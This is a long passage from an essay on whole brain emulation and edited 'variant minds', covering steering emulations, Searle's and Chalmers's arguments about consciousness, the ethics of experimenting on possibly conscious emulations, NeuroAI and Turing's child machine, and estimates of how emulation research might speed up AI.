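Years of work on artificial networks that anyone can inspect have produced only partial explanations, so a complete list of someone's synapses is unlikely to be enough to explain how their mind works. Small changes may also spread in a brain as they do in these networks, since a brain also learns most of what it knows from experience and may group things in unexpected ways. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) is more cautious. It expresses doubt that understanding artificial networks will directly reveal how biological ones operate, but suggests that the attempt could improve neuroscientists' questions and experiments. Lillicrap and Kording allow that brains might be easier to understand than artificial networks, for instance if brains are more modular.

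The methods carry over to emulated brains less well than the warnings do. Vetter's team judged each model by 240 answers, which a language model can write in minutes for very little money. If an emulated person took a minute over each answer, the same test would take four hours and, at $40,000 an hour, cost $160,000. Trying 30 features at five strengths each would cost $24 million. Fine-tuning also depends on gradients, which are harder to get from an emulated brain.

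Steering does not need gradients, so the owner of an emulation could record its activity when the emulated person was frightened and when she was calm, subtract one average from the other, and add the difference back. In a language model, every layer reads from the same activation and adds to it, so a vector added at one point can influence all the later layers. Neuroscientists know of no single channel like this in the brain, so the owner would have to find out which neurons to adjust, and when.

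Language models are also easy to reset. Their weights do not normally change while they run, so every test can start from the same state, and a steering vector works as well in the thousandth conversation as in the first. Removing the vector restores the original model. The owner of an emulation could also return to a saved copy, but a surgeon operating on a living brain has no copy to restore. However, an emulation accurate enough to learn would keep changing after each edit, and its synapses might gradually cancel or exaggerate the edit. Similarly, people who take tranquillisers for several weeks often find that the same dose calms them less.

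## Whether running an altered model produces a mind

Step 4 of the argument says that running the altered model yields a mind. Suppose an edit works and an emulated person stays calmer for months. If having a mind means being able to reason, learn and pursue goals, an emulation that behaves like a person already has one. Many philosophers mean more than this by "mind". John Searle asks whether a computer understands anything, and the neuroscientist Anil Seth asks whether it is conscious, meaning whether it feels like anything to be that system. An emulation that passes every test of calmness might still not feel calm.

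### Searle's water pipes

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, imagines himself in a locked room with Chinese writing and rules in English for answering one string of symbols with another. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. He concludes that no computer understands anything merely by running a program, because a computer also just matches symbols by their shapes.

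Some AI researchers replied with a program that simulates every firing at the synapses of a Chinese speaker's brain. They argued that if the speaker understands Chinese, the program must too. Searle answers by imagining a man who runs the program with water pipes instead of a computer. Each connection stands for a synapse, and the man looks up which valves to open until the right answer comes out. Searle thinks that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He thinks the two together don't either, since the man could carry out the whole procedure in his imagination and still not understand. The program copies the pattern of firing, he says, but not the brain's power to produce understanding. He sees no more reason to expect a simulated mind to understand than to expect a simulated rainstorm to get anyone wet.

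Searle accepts that machines can think, because he regards brains as machines. He expects that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours would think too. He treats whether a different chemistry could produce thought as an empirical question, like whether anything could photosynthesise without chlorophyll. So if he is right, people might still make a variant mind by altering living tissue, or some other material with the same causal powers, but not by altering a computer model and running it.

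The pipe example is persuasive partly because readers picture too few pipes. If each of the brain's 170 trillion synapses carried one signal a second, a man who opened one valve a second would need more than five million years to simulate one second of thought. Nobody has reliable intuitions about such a system. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, adds that it seems just as strange for a mass of neurons to be conscious, even though this does happen.

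### Replacing neurons one at a time

In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) holds that any system with the same "functional organization" as a conscious one has the same experiences. He thinks consciousness is like computing, which depends only on how a system's parts affect one another, so any material that reproduces the pattern will do. This is why a simulated computer is a computer, even though a simulated rainstorm is not wet. Two systems share an organisation if their parts correspond, have the same possible states, and affect one another in the same ways. The description of the parts must be detailed enough to determine how the system would behave, and he thinks a neuron-by-neuron description is probably enough.

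He argues for the principle by assuming that it is false.

1. Suppose that a robot's silicon chips have exactly the same organisation as Chalmers's brain, but the robot experiences nothing.
2. Surgeons could turn his brain into a copy of the robot's by replacing one neuron with a chip that does the same job, then another, until no neurons remained.
3. His organisation would stay the same throughout, and so would his behaviour. At a basketball game, he would go on admiring the bright red and yellow uniforms.
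4. He is conscious at the start and not at the end, so his experience either vanishes at a single replacement or fades over many.
5. If it vanishes, one neuron makes the difference between rich experience and none. No known fundamental law of nature has a jump like that.
6. If it fades, there is a stage at which he sees a dull pink but sincerely judges that he sees bright red. He is rational and attentive, yet wrong about nearly everything he experiences.
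7. Both outcomes are very hard to believe, so the robot is probably conscious after all.

Searle suggested another possibility, in which the patient knows he is going blind but hears his own voice say that he sees red. Chalmers replies that a new belief would have to show up in some process in the brain, but the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before, and Searle surely doesn't think the chips have the new belief.

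This leaves open whether the robot's experiences are the same as his. It might see blue where he sees red. If so, two brains somewhere in the series would differ in no more than a tenth of their parts but have noticeably different experiences. A surgeon could install the chips from one as a backup circuit in the other, with a switch between chips and neurons. Flipping the switch would make an apple look red, then blue, then red again to the person with the implant, who would notice no change. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe. He admits that a much faster copy is a partial exception, because nobody could swap its circuits directly with a brain's, but he thinks it would be arbitrary for speed alone to change experience.

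Chalmers offers these as plausibility arguments, not proofs. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, disputes the choice in step 4. If consciousness has vague boundaries, and the brain activity behind it works as a whole, the patient might be neither definitely conscious nor definitely unconscious during a series of replacements. No single neuron would then determine whether the patient was conscious, and the patient need never clearly see dull pink.

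*Everything and More* describes an experiment that others might use against step 6. People glimpse three rows of four letters. They can report any one row if told which row immediately afterwards, but otherwise only three or four letters in all. The philosopher Ned Block infers that people experience more than they can report. Even if he is right, they are not mistaken in the way the patient in step 6 would be, because they say they saw all the letters, and on Block's account they did.

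### What a variant would need

Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, arranges the main views in order of how much they require.

| View | What a system needs in order to have a mind like ours |
|---|---|
| Behaviourism | a tendency to behave as we do |
| Input-output functionalism | a brain whose outputs depend on its inputs as ours do, whatever happens in between |
| Mainstream functionalism | a brain whose inner workings have the same organisation as ours |
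| Organicism | a living body with biological processes like ours |

On the first two views, a designer might not need an emulation, because a behavioural predictor good enough to run a robot could have a mind, and retraining it could produce a slightly different one. Pelczar accepts a version of input-output functionalism and applies it even to "Blockhead", an imaginary person whose brain has been replaced by a computer that looks up every response in an enormous set of spreadsheets. Mainstream functionalists deny that Blockhead has a mind, because nothing in it works like a brain. They would accept that an edited emulation has a mind if it kept enough of the original organisation.

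The views also disagree about which edits change a mind. Pelczar imagines surgeons who reverse the part of a brain that stores a belief and, at the same moment, rewire its connections so that nothing else in the brain changes. He says the person still holds the old belief. If so, an edit that never affects how the brain responds to its inputs does not change the mind.

### Living tissue

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), Seth argues against computational functionalism, the view that the right computations are enough for consciousness. *Computation & Consciousness* objects that arguments of this kind depend on an ambiguity in the word "computation". But Seth specifies that he means the step-by-step manipulation of symbols that digital computers carry out. He thinks brains may depend on processes that such computation can only approximate, including continuously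 varying electric fields, exact timing and chemicals that drift between cells.

He also defends biological naturalism, which he defines as the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He allows that life might not have to be carbon-based. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), he emphasises that organisms continually maintain themselves, sense their internal condition and have a stake in staying alive. But he does not need to show that life is necessary for consciousness in order to doubt that digital AI can be conscious. It is very likely enough to show that computation alone does not produce consciousness.

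In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article, Kleiner replies that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel distinguishes two forms of biological naturalism in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* and finds neither entirely compelling. On the other side, *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) claims that AI has weakened the case for computational functionalism by reproducing human abilities, and arguably passing the Turing test, without being conscious. This is weak evidence against mainstream functionalists, who never treated behaviour as enough for consciousness. The argument also assumes that these systems are not conscious, which a behaviourist would dispute.

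Biological views of the mind have different implications for emulations. Pelczar cites Rosa Cao as discussing the view that only biological material can perform the functions a mind needs. If that view is correct, a software emulation will not work as a brain does, and its makers may be able to see the failure. Block thinks biology may contribute something besides function. If it does, an emulation could behave perfectly and feel nothing, and no test of behaviour would reveal the lack of feeling.

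Chalmers's principle is compatible with the first of these views because, as Mogensen notes, it allows that the laws of nature might let only neurons and similar cells have the right organisation. But the principle contradicts Block's view. The processes on Seth's list raise the same choice. If drifting chemicals affect what a brain does, an emulation has to reproduce their effects. If they affect neither behaviour nor judgement, anyone who thinks they matter to consciousness has to accept one of the strange results in steps 5 and 6, or avoid them as Mogensen does. Functionalists therefore have the better case, though not a decisive one.

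### Whether a slight edit could end experience

Even if an emulation of a person is conscious, a slightly altered copy might not be. In the gradual-replacement argument, the brain's organisation stays the same at every step, but an edit changes it. Chalmers says his principle "does not even come into play" when a silicon system fails to duplicate the original's organisation. He also accepts that experience can fade when functioning changes, as when people fall asleep. Propofol, a common anaesthetic, works mainly by strengthening the effect of one inhibitory transmitter and can make a patient unconscious in under a minute. An edit to one type of receptor might also make an emulation unconscious.

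Chalmers expects fundamental laws to have no sudden jumps, so a small enough change in organisation should make only a small change in experience. Let E(o) measure how much a system with organisation o experiences. If E is continuous and E(o) is above zero, every system within some distance δ of o is also conscious. But continuity doesn't determine how large δ is, and the designer's edit may go beyond it.

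Chalmers's principle is more helpful if the designer compares the variant with an imagined living person whose brain has exactly the variant's organisation, rather than with the brain she copied. If that person would be conscious, the principle implies that the variant is conscious too. For some edits, doctors already know whether such a person would be conscious. Patients who take a moderate dose of a tranquilliser are calmer but still conscious, so an edit that accurately reproduces the drug's effects should leave the emulation conscious. Ordinary people's brains also differ considerably from one another, so a variant within the normal human range should be conscious if the original emulation is.

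No known person can repeat 256 digits after hearing them once without trained memory techniques. To tell whether a model altered to do this would have experiences, its designer would need to know which kinds of organisation produce experience, a question Chalmers leaves open. Pelczar's definitions of functionalism cover such variants, because under them similar systems have correspondingly similar mental properties. But he does not try to say how much similarity his own version of the view requires.

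Theories of consciousness give conflicting answers. Mandelbaum's *Everything and More* describes the higher-order thought theory, on which a feeling becomes conscious when the person has a thought about it. On the global workspace theory, which Gurnee's team applied to Claude, information becomes conscious when it is available to many processes at once. If an edit stopped an emulation from having thoughts about its pain, but the pain could still affect its speech, memory and plans, the first theory implies that the pain would no longer be conscious, and the second implies that it would still be conscious. To choose between the theories, researchers will probably have to rely on experiments with people, who can describe what they experience.

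The designer could also ask the variant whether it has experiences. Its answer would carry some weight if Chalmers is right that rational beings are usually correct about their own experiences. But he excludes people with damaged judgement, such as blind patients who insist that they can see, and an edit might cause similar damage. If the designer keeps the variants that complain least, some may suffer less, but others may suffer just as much and have lost the ability to say so. A surgical patient given a paralysing drug and too little anaesthetic can likewise be awake but unable to tell anyone. To distinguish these cases, the designer would have to know how feelings lead to reports and whether her edit had disrupted that process.

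### Experiments on beings that may suffer

Anders Sandberg, who wrote the 2008 roadmap with Bostrom, considered such experiments in a 2014 article on the ethics of brain emulation. *Can software suffer?* (2014), a summary of the article, lists some of his questions: whether emulations can suffer, how their makers could guarantee them a good quality of life, when it is right to stop or restart one, and whether stopping one copy matters if others are still running. He concludes that modellers urgently need safeguards against suffering in software.

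Sandberg proposes a "principle of assuming the most", under which researchers should assume that an emulation could have every mental property of the animal or person it copies, and treat it accordingly. Variants need a stricter rule, because an edit might produce pain or terror worse than anything the original could feel. Simulated pain relief, which Sandberg also discusses, would help in some experiments. It would be less useful for testing whether a variant recovers quickly from disappointment, because the variant would have to feel disappointed during the test.

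If every variant is a person, trial and error raises ethical problems. A search that runs 1,000 variants for 100 hours each contains more than 11 years of experience, and raising them all from birth to the age of 20 would bring the total to 20,000 years. Most of the variants would be failures. Some failed edits would probably leave nobody there to suffer, as in a deep coma, but others could leave somebody confused, frightened or in constant pain. The person whose brain was copied might have agreed to the experiment, but the variants could not have agreed to the edits that made them. Children can't consent to being born either, but this search would create a thousand people in order to keep one.

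Stopping a failed variant might amount to killing it. The designer could save its state when she stops it, but somebody would then have to decide whether to run it again. If it was in pain when she stopped it, restarting it unchanged would continue the pain, and repairing it would require another edit with uncertain effects.

*Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) says that high confidence about whether AI systems can be conscious is hard to justify, and that researchers must not ignore the possibility of building conscious ones. In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a ban, until 2050, on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. Seth warns that systems which only appear conscious also raise serious ethical problems. If emulations feel nothing, a ban on editing them would stop useful research without protecting anyone.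 But if a designer runs a thousand variants and thinks there is a one in ten chance that they are conscious, she is accepting that same risk of experimenting on a thousand people.

She could reduce the risk by first testing edits on small pieces of emulated tissue, as far as the trait allows. She could also begin with changes that living people have already undergone and tolerated, and end a trial at the first sign of distress. A better explanatory model would help most, because she could use it to rule out edits that were not worth trying. If it reduced the search from 1,000 variants to ten, the other 990 would be spared. Cheaper computing would increase the risk. At a thousandth of today's price, more laboratories could afford to run 1,000 variants, and the variants would suffer no less.

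## How much of the brain must be understood to build an artificial mind

The argument for variant minds claims that an accurate model of the mind would make it possible to build a new one, not that such a model is necessary. Parents create new minds without one, but they inherit a method that works. Engineers have to find their own, and people disagree about how much they need to know about the brain to do it. Landgrebe and Smith set the highest requirement, since they think engineers could match human intelligence only by emulating the human nervous system. Alan Turing thought engineers could manage with very little knowledge of the brain, and suggested in 1950 that they build a fairly simple machine and educate it.

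### Principles of the brain

In 2023 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and 26 colleagues, including Lillicrap and Kording, argued that AI needs more ideas from neuroscience, and called the combined field NeuroAI. They think much of human intelligence is far older than language. Animals have been evolving ways to move about, find food and cope with surprises for hundreds of millions of years, while people have been talking for perhaps a few hundred thousand. Zador's group proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial beaver would have to build a dam as well as a real beaver. They expect engineers who study animals' neural circuits to pass it sooner.

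Supporters of this approach also point out how little data and power a brain needs. A child of 13 has heard perhaps 100 million words. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is about a hundred thousand times as many. The child's brain runs on about 20 watts, and a single H100 processor can use 700.

The comparison of words is a little unfair, because a child also sees, hears and touches things, and her genes give her a head start. Engineers have also made programs learn from less data without waiting for advances in neuroscience. In 2015, a program from DeepMind learned to play Atari video games from about 38 days of play per game. By 2021, a program called EfficientZero needed only two hours per game to do about as well as human testers on a typical game in a set of 26. It did this by learning to predict what would happen in the game and planning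 ahead.

Neuroscience has helped AI. The first artificial neurons were simplified versions of real ones, and the layout of the networks that mastered ImageNet owes something to studies of vision in cats. But those networks apply the same weights at every position in a picture, which a brain has no obvious way to do. Richard Sutton drew on psychology and mathematics for temporal-difference learning, a method of learning from errors in predicted reward that is sometimes given as another example of neuroscience helping AI. He published it in 1988, nearly a decade before neuroscientists found that dopamine neurons behave in a similar way. The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) attributes to neuroscience perhaps 20 per cent of the major advances in neural networks over their whole history, but only about 5 per cent of those in the past 15 years.

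Zador's group could reply that engineers have made the most progress where brains have the smallest advantage, on tasks that are recent in evolutionary terms, such as writing essays, rather than on older ones, such as building dams in a fast river. That may be true, but it only supports the claim that neuroscience would help to build artificial animals or systems that learn faster and at lower cost. It does not show that nobody can build an artificial mind without neuroscience.

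### Only the learning algorithm

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks engineers could write a program that learns as people do without understanding most of the brain. He believes the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, uses much the same learning algorithm throughout. Engineers would need to work out that algorithm, but not how neurons carry it out.

He compares copying a brain cell by cell to running Pong, the 1972 table tennis game, by simulating every transistor in the machine. Even the fastest modern computer could not run this simulation at the game's normal speed. But a beginner who knows the rules of Pong can write a version in an afternoon, and it will run on almost any computer.

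It is sometimes possible to reproduce what a biological circuit does without fully understanding how it works. Physiologists have spent decades working out how a circuit in the lobster's stomach produces its rhythm, but a programmer can produce a rhythm with a sine function in a single line of code. Hanson has made a similar argument from artificial ears. A cochlear implant stimulates the hearing nerve through about 20 electrodes, in place of thousands of hair cells, and many users can follow a conversation.

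Knowing the algorithm could also greatly reduce the computing needed. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives a figure of 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second for simulating a human brain's neurons and synapses in moderate detail. Skipping synapses while they are idle, along with other optimizations, might reduce this to between 3 × 10^17 and 10^18. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith estimated that 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough to do what the brain does, given the right program. If both estimates are right, running that program would take at most 1/300 as much computing as simulating the brain's parts.

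Byrnes therefore expects human intelligence to be easier to understand than the entire nervous system of a tiny worm. People can say what human intelligence does, such as learning languages and inventing tools, and can look for an algorithm that would do it. Nobody has a list of what a worm's neurons are for. A chemical that one of them releases might help the worm avoid a predator that appears once in twelve generations, or it might be waste.

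Yet Davy Deng, a doctoral student quoted by the McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at MIT, thinks the most promising route to whole brain emulation starts with a small worm. The two views are compatible because copying a brain is a different goal from finding the principles of intelligence, which can be done without modelling the chemical or the worm. The worm has only about 300 neurons, and researchers copying it can include the chemical without knowing what it is for.

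Some evidence suggests that the cortex is as uniform as Byrnes thinks. In 2000 Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur reported on ferrets whose nerves they had rerouted soon after birth, so that signals from one eye reached the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. As adults, the ferrets responded to lights shown to that eye as sights rather than sounds, but their vision through the rerouted pathway was less sharp than normal. Regions of the cortex also differ in their layers and types of cell, and nobody knows how much those differences affect what each region can learn.

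The approach has a more basic limitation for building a slightly different human, because it keeps only what is useful, and what counts as useful depends on the purpose. A person's dislike of crowds, for example, might come from a quirk in her brain that serves no purpose. An engineer writing a program that learns would be right to leave the quirk out, but one building a variant of that person would have to keep it, unless the quirk was what the engineer meant to change.

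### Turing's child machine

Turing's proposal required even less knowledge of the brain. He estimated how long it would take to program a computer to play the imitation game, now called the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and decides which is which. He guessed that the program would need about a billion binary digits. He could write about a thousand a day, so 60 programmers would need about 50 years if they never had to discard any work.

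Turing wanted a faster way to build a thinking machine, so he suggested that programmers imitate a child's mind and then educate it. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets." Programmers would try one child machine, see how well it learned, change it and try again. He thought this would be quicker than evolution because an experimenter can choose which changes to try instead of relying on random mutations. He added that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" the pupil.

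This is a good description of how engineers now make language models, using what Lillicrap and Kording call a recipe. But the 70 billion weights of Llama 3.1 70B, at the usual 16 bits each, take up more than a thousand times the storage Turing thought would be enough. He also pictured a teacher giving orders, rewards and punishments. Engineers do use rewards, but a language model first learns by predicting the next token in more text than anyone could read in thousands of lifetimes.

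A child machine is easy to vary, since a different starting program or education will produce a different adult. The experimenter doesn't need to know how either adult works, but she has to raise each variant before she can see what she has made. Hiesinger describes the same drawback in brains.

### Birds and aeroplanes

The history of flight supports only part of the claim that engineers can do without neuroscience. People who make this claim often point out that aeroplanes don't flap their wings, which is a good comparison.

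In May 1900 Wilbur Wright wrote to the engineer Octave Chanute that buzzards, when a gust tips them sideways, recover their balance by twisting the tips of their wings. The Wright brothers controlled their gliders in the same way, with cables that twisted the wings. In 1941, however, Orville said that he could not think of anything they had first learned from birds. He remembered that they worked out a principle for themselves and then watched birds to see whether the birds used it too. Both accounts may be true, since the brothers had tested a kite with twisting wings in 1899, and Wilbur may have noticed the twisting in buzzards because he already suspected that it mattered.

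They learned more from other people's measurements, some of which did begin with birds. Otto Lilienthal had studied storks and measured the lift on curved surfaces shaped like their wings. Engineers calculated lift with the formula

L = k · V² · A · C,

where V is the speed of the air, A is the area of the wing, C depends on the wing's shape and angle, and k is a constant. For more than a century they had used 0.005 for k, with lift in pounds, speed in miles an hour and area in square feet. The Wrights' gliders lifted much less than they expected. From their own tests they worked out that k was about 0.0033, so the old value promised half as much lift again as a wing would deliver. They then tested some 200 small wings in a wind tunnel to find good values of C.

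The Wrights therefore needed to understand lift and balance quite well, but could ignore feathers, muscles and eggs. This fits the view that engineers need the principles of intelligence without the biological details, and gives much less support to the view that they need no principles. Nobody knows whether intelligence has principles as short as the formula for lift. Lillicrap and Kording argue that most of what a trained network contains may come from the world and have no short description.

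The comparison with flight also fails because everyone can tell whether a machine is flying, but people disagree about whether one has a mind. An aeroplane cannot perch on a branch, but nobody concludes that it only appears to fly. When a program lacks something that humans have, such as a body or a fear of death, some people consider this as unimportant as an aeroplane's lack of feathers, while others take it as proof that the program has no mind.

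### Minds built from human writing

Engineers taught language models to write by training them on text written by people, whereas nobody taught an aeroplane to fly by training it on recordings of birds. The engineers had no model of the brain, and by 2025 the results already made it hard to believe that they needed one.

In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits. Each scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal, which only 67 of the 630 human contestants won. The same year, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a version of Turing's game with five-minute conversations. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when it was told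 to play a particular character. Turing had predicted that by about 2000, judges would be fooled in at least 30 per cent of such conversations. More recent systems can do considerably more.

These results count against Landgrebe and Smith's claim that only an emulation of the nervous system could match human intelligence, although the two could reply that winning a medal is a small part of intelligence. The results also count against a strict reading of Byrnes's position, because language models learn by gradient descent, which most neuroscientists doubt the brain uses in the same form. Engineers seem to need a good learning algorithm, but not necessarily the brain's. The results have less bearing on the position of Zador's group, since they don't test physical skills such as building a dam.

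People still dispute whether these systems have minds. Searle's objection applies to them as much as to the programs of 1980, and so do Seth's doubts about consciousness in anything that isn't alive. Other doubts concern what the systems can do. Their weights normally stay fixed after training, so a model doesn't learn from a conversation as a person does, unless something stores notes for it. Byrnes thinks language models are brilliant at applying what people already know but much weaker at working out something new.

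That last doubt has become harder to defend. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two four-by-four tables of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to a program and another program to test them. The language models therefore did not make the discovery on their own, but mathematicians also test their ideas and discard most of them.

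These systems still owe something to the human mind. People wrote all of their training text, at least until programs began to write much of the internet. Human text contains people's arguments, jokes and mistakes, often with the reasoning written out step by step. To predict such text well, a network has to imitate some of the thinking that produced it.

Engineers can sometimes do without human examples. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. After three days it won all 100 games against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. But Go has a built-in score, because the rules determine who wins. No one has a score for good conversation that doesn't depend on people, and no one has trained a program to talk sensibly without any human writing.

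Defenders of the converse could use this to argue that a language model's makers do have a model of the human mind, which gradient descent found and stored in the weights. The ease of making Centaur from Llama gives this argument some support. But if having a file of numbers that nobody can explain counts as having a model, then building a mind doesn't require understanding one.

### Why a variant is easier than a copy

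A team can build a working mind of some sort without getting every detail right. To copy one person's mind, it has to get right every detail that makes her who she is. Imagine that a mind has 20 features, that a team has a 90 per cent chance of making each one close enough to the original person's, and that it has a 99 per cent chance of at least keeping each one within the normal human range. If the features are independent, the chances for all 20 are

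0.90^20 ≈ 12% and 0.99^20 ≈ 82%.

On these made-up figures, the team has a 12 per cent chance of copying the person and a 70 per cent chance of producing a healthy mind that no one has ever had. Real features are not independent, and combinations of normal settings can fail, as averaged model neurons do. These problems would lower both chances but would be unlikely to remove the gap between them.

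The team might not know which it had achieved. A researcher named Brown told the McGovern Institute that scientists have no consensus on what makes an emulation "good enough". Brown also warned that people could harm themselves by giving up their health or agency to build a digital model that isn't really them. Zanichelli and colleagues define a minimal brain emulation as one that has nearly all of the brain's neurons and an accurate map of their synapses, distinguishes cell types, and runs at the timescale on which neurons fire. Its model neurons can be very simple, and the definition doesn't require it to learn. A human emulation that only just qualified might form no lasting memories, like Molaison after his operation, which would make it very different from the person scanned.

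Errors in the rules for slow change would be harder to spot. Suppose a team doesn't know how fast a memory fades and tries two rules. In both, the memory's strength after time t is e^(−t/τ), but τ is ten days in one and one day in the other.

| Time since the event | Strength if τ is ten days | Strength if τ is one day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 99.997% | 99.965% |
| One week | 50% | 0.1% |

A half-minute test would almost certainly miss the difference between the two emulations, but a week later only one would still remember a party. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* adds that wrong rules might put an emulation into states that no living brain could reach, and nobody knows what would happen then.

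An inaccurate emulation that works at all therefore supports the weak conclusion but not the strong one, because the team did not choose any of its differences from the original.

### Partial brain emulation

Some people who worry about the dangers of AI think emulation research is dangerous because an emulation could work while being far from truly human, and they expect researchers to build that kind first. They agree that a faithful emulation of a decent person could be valuable, because it would be a powerful artificial mind with human values.

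The argument begins with the many separate problems researchers must solve to emulate a whole brain. They have to model the wiring, the fast electrical signals, the slow changes in synapses, the effects of hormones and much else. Some of these problems are far harder than others, so researchers will not solve them all at once. For years they will have partial brain emulations, which capture some of what makes brains capable without reproducing a whole person. A partial emulation could be a whole mouse cortex, or just one neuron that behaves accurately for weeks.

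AI companies could then use these parts. They might take an emulated mouse cortex, make it a thousand times larger, and train it as they train other networks. The result could be powerful without being human, or even mouse-like. On this view, solving between 5 and 95 per cent of the problems would make the world more dangerous, and only a team that solved nearly all of them would do any good. Schons describes the same possibility as a benefit, because people could use emulations to study the computational solutions found in nature and apply them elsewhere.

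Machine learning makes the worry more serious. A team that can't measure how synapses change over days will be tempted to train the missing rules, adjusting them until the emulation does something useful. Lappalainen's team did this on a small scale when they trained a model of part of a fly's visual system on a task. Training can easily make a system more capable, because its makers can score its performance, but many different rules would score equally well, so it is much harder to make the missing part human. The emulation might behave just like a particular woman for 30 seconds, then slowly become somebody or something else as the trained rules took effect.

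Such a system would literally be a variant mind, part human and part trained. Its makers would not have chosen what it became, and they might find it harder to predict than a person or an ordinary AI.

A careful team could in principle copy a whole brain without studying or releasing any of its parts, but even Sandberg and Bostrom's plan includes testing the methods on small pieces of tissue and small animals. A team that can copy a whole cortex can also copy a small piece of it. It would also be very difficult to keep everything secret for the decades that Schons expects the work to take.

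A stronger reply is that copied parts of a brain may be of little use to anyone who can't explain how they work. Engineers can already inspect every activation in a language model, but they still have no theory of intelligence. Those who fear partial emulations can answer that AI companies don't need a theory. The companies improved language models for years by enlarging and training them, and they could try the same with an emulated piece of cortex. No one knows whether that would outperform the networks they already have.

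### Maps of the brain and innate drives

Byrnes agrees that a project to emulate a whole human would probably do harm, but he supports connectomics, the mapping of brains. He divides the brain into two parts. The first, which includes the cortex and some other regions, acquires nearly all its content through learning. The second, the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives such as hunger, fear and perhaps the beginnings of compassion.

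He thinks a map of a whole brain would reveal little new about how the cortex learns. Neuroscientists have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex and mapped a cubic millimetre of it, after recording the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons. A wiring diagram shows what an animal has learned but is a poor guide to how it learns. The innate drives, however, come from perhaps a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own job. Laboratories thoroughly study only about ten groups a year, so if there are 3,000, studying them all would take 300 years. Neuroscientists could use a map to choose which groups to study first.

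Byrnes's opponents doubt that anyone can keep knowledge of the brain's drives separate from knowledge of how it learns. A whole-brain map includes the cortex, and they are not sure that existing data already contain whatever an AI company would want from that part of the map. Some also doubt that a researcher can understand what drives do in a very intelligent mind without first understanding intelligence. Byrnes seems right that a static map reveals little about learning. It is less clear that such a map would reveal much about compassion, since Shiu's team could interpret their map of the fly brain partly because they already knew which neurons detect sugar.

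If Byrnes is right about the brain, many of the differences people would choose in a new mind, such as less fear or more kindness, would be changes to the drives. A designer with a working learning algorithm and a good account of the drives could change one drive and let the new mind grow up, without editing 170 trillion synapses or knowing what any of them stored. She would still have to wait to see how the change worked out, because a child born with less fear will also have different experiences.

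An engineer who knew only the brain's learning algorithm might build an artificial mind, but she could not make one only slightly different from a human's. With nothing human to guide its learning, the mind would probably become something much stranger. Building some artificial mind may therefore require less knowledge of the brain than building a nearly human one.

### One day sooner

The danger of partial emulations depends on how much brain research would speed up AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates the effect of spending $100 million on emulation research before human-level AI exists. It multiplies neuroscience's share of AI progress by the fraction of annual spending on the relevant neuroscience that $100 million represents.

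| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience's share of AI progress | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| $100 million as a share of relevant neuroscience | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| Time saved per year of AI progress | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

The memo concludes that the money would probably make such AI arrive about a day sooner. Its author wrote the main text with help from Anthropic's Claude, which also wrote most of the appendices, including the one with this calculation. The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on percentages that are guesses based on a short list of past advances.

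Averages can also hide a rare breakthrough. The memo considers a 20 per cent chance per decade that neuroscientists discover something fundamental that speeds up AI by five years. The average gain would be one year per decade, or 10 per cent, which is the high figure in the table. With that figure and the central figure for the money's share, the $100 million would save between two and three days a year.

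People who fear partial emulations have a better objection to the second percentage, which assumes that a dollar spent on emulation is no more useful to AI than a dollar spent on any other relevant neuroscience. They think emulation research aims directly at whatever makes brains intelligent, so money spent on it might be much more useful. If it were ten times as useful, the central estimate would rise to about eight days. Only a far larger factor would change the timing by years. The estimate is reassuring about one modest grant, but less reassuring about a project costing the tens of billions of dollars that Schons expects a human emulation to need.

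### Which comes first

Neuromorphic AI borrows principles or parts from the brain without copying any particular brain. It has a built-in advantage in any race with emulation, because its makers can use whichever discoveries come first. Suppose that an emulation needs ten discoveries, each with an even chance of being made by a certain date, and that any three of them would be enough for a new kind of AI. The chance that researchers have made all ten is 1 in 1,024. The chance that they have made at least three is

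1 − (1 + 10 + 45)/1,024 ≈ 95%.

The odds are less lopsided if the discoveries tend to come together, or if one of them is essential to both projects. Still, there is no obvious reason for the full set to arrive before a useful part of it. Bostrom raised this concern in *Superintelligence* (2014), warning that work intended to produce emulations might lead to neuromorphic AI instead. Neuromorphic AI, loosely defined, already has a long history, since every artificial neural network borrows something from the brain. But if the term covers only systems with parts taken from detailed models of real tissue, nobody has built one that could compete with a language model.

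AI whose design draws very little on the brain may arrive before human brain emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* forecasts human-level AI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, whereas Schons does not expect a human emulation before the late 2040s. Fewer than 500 people in the world work specifically on brain emulation.

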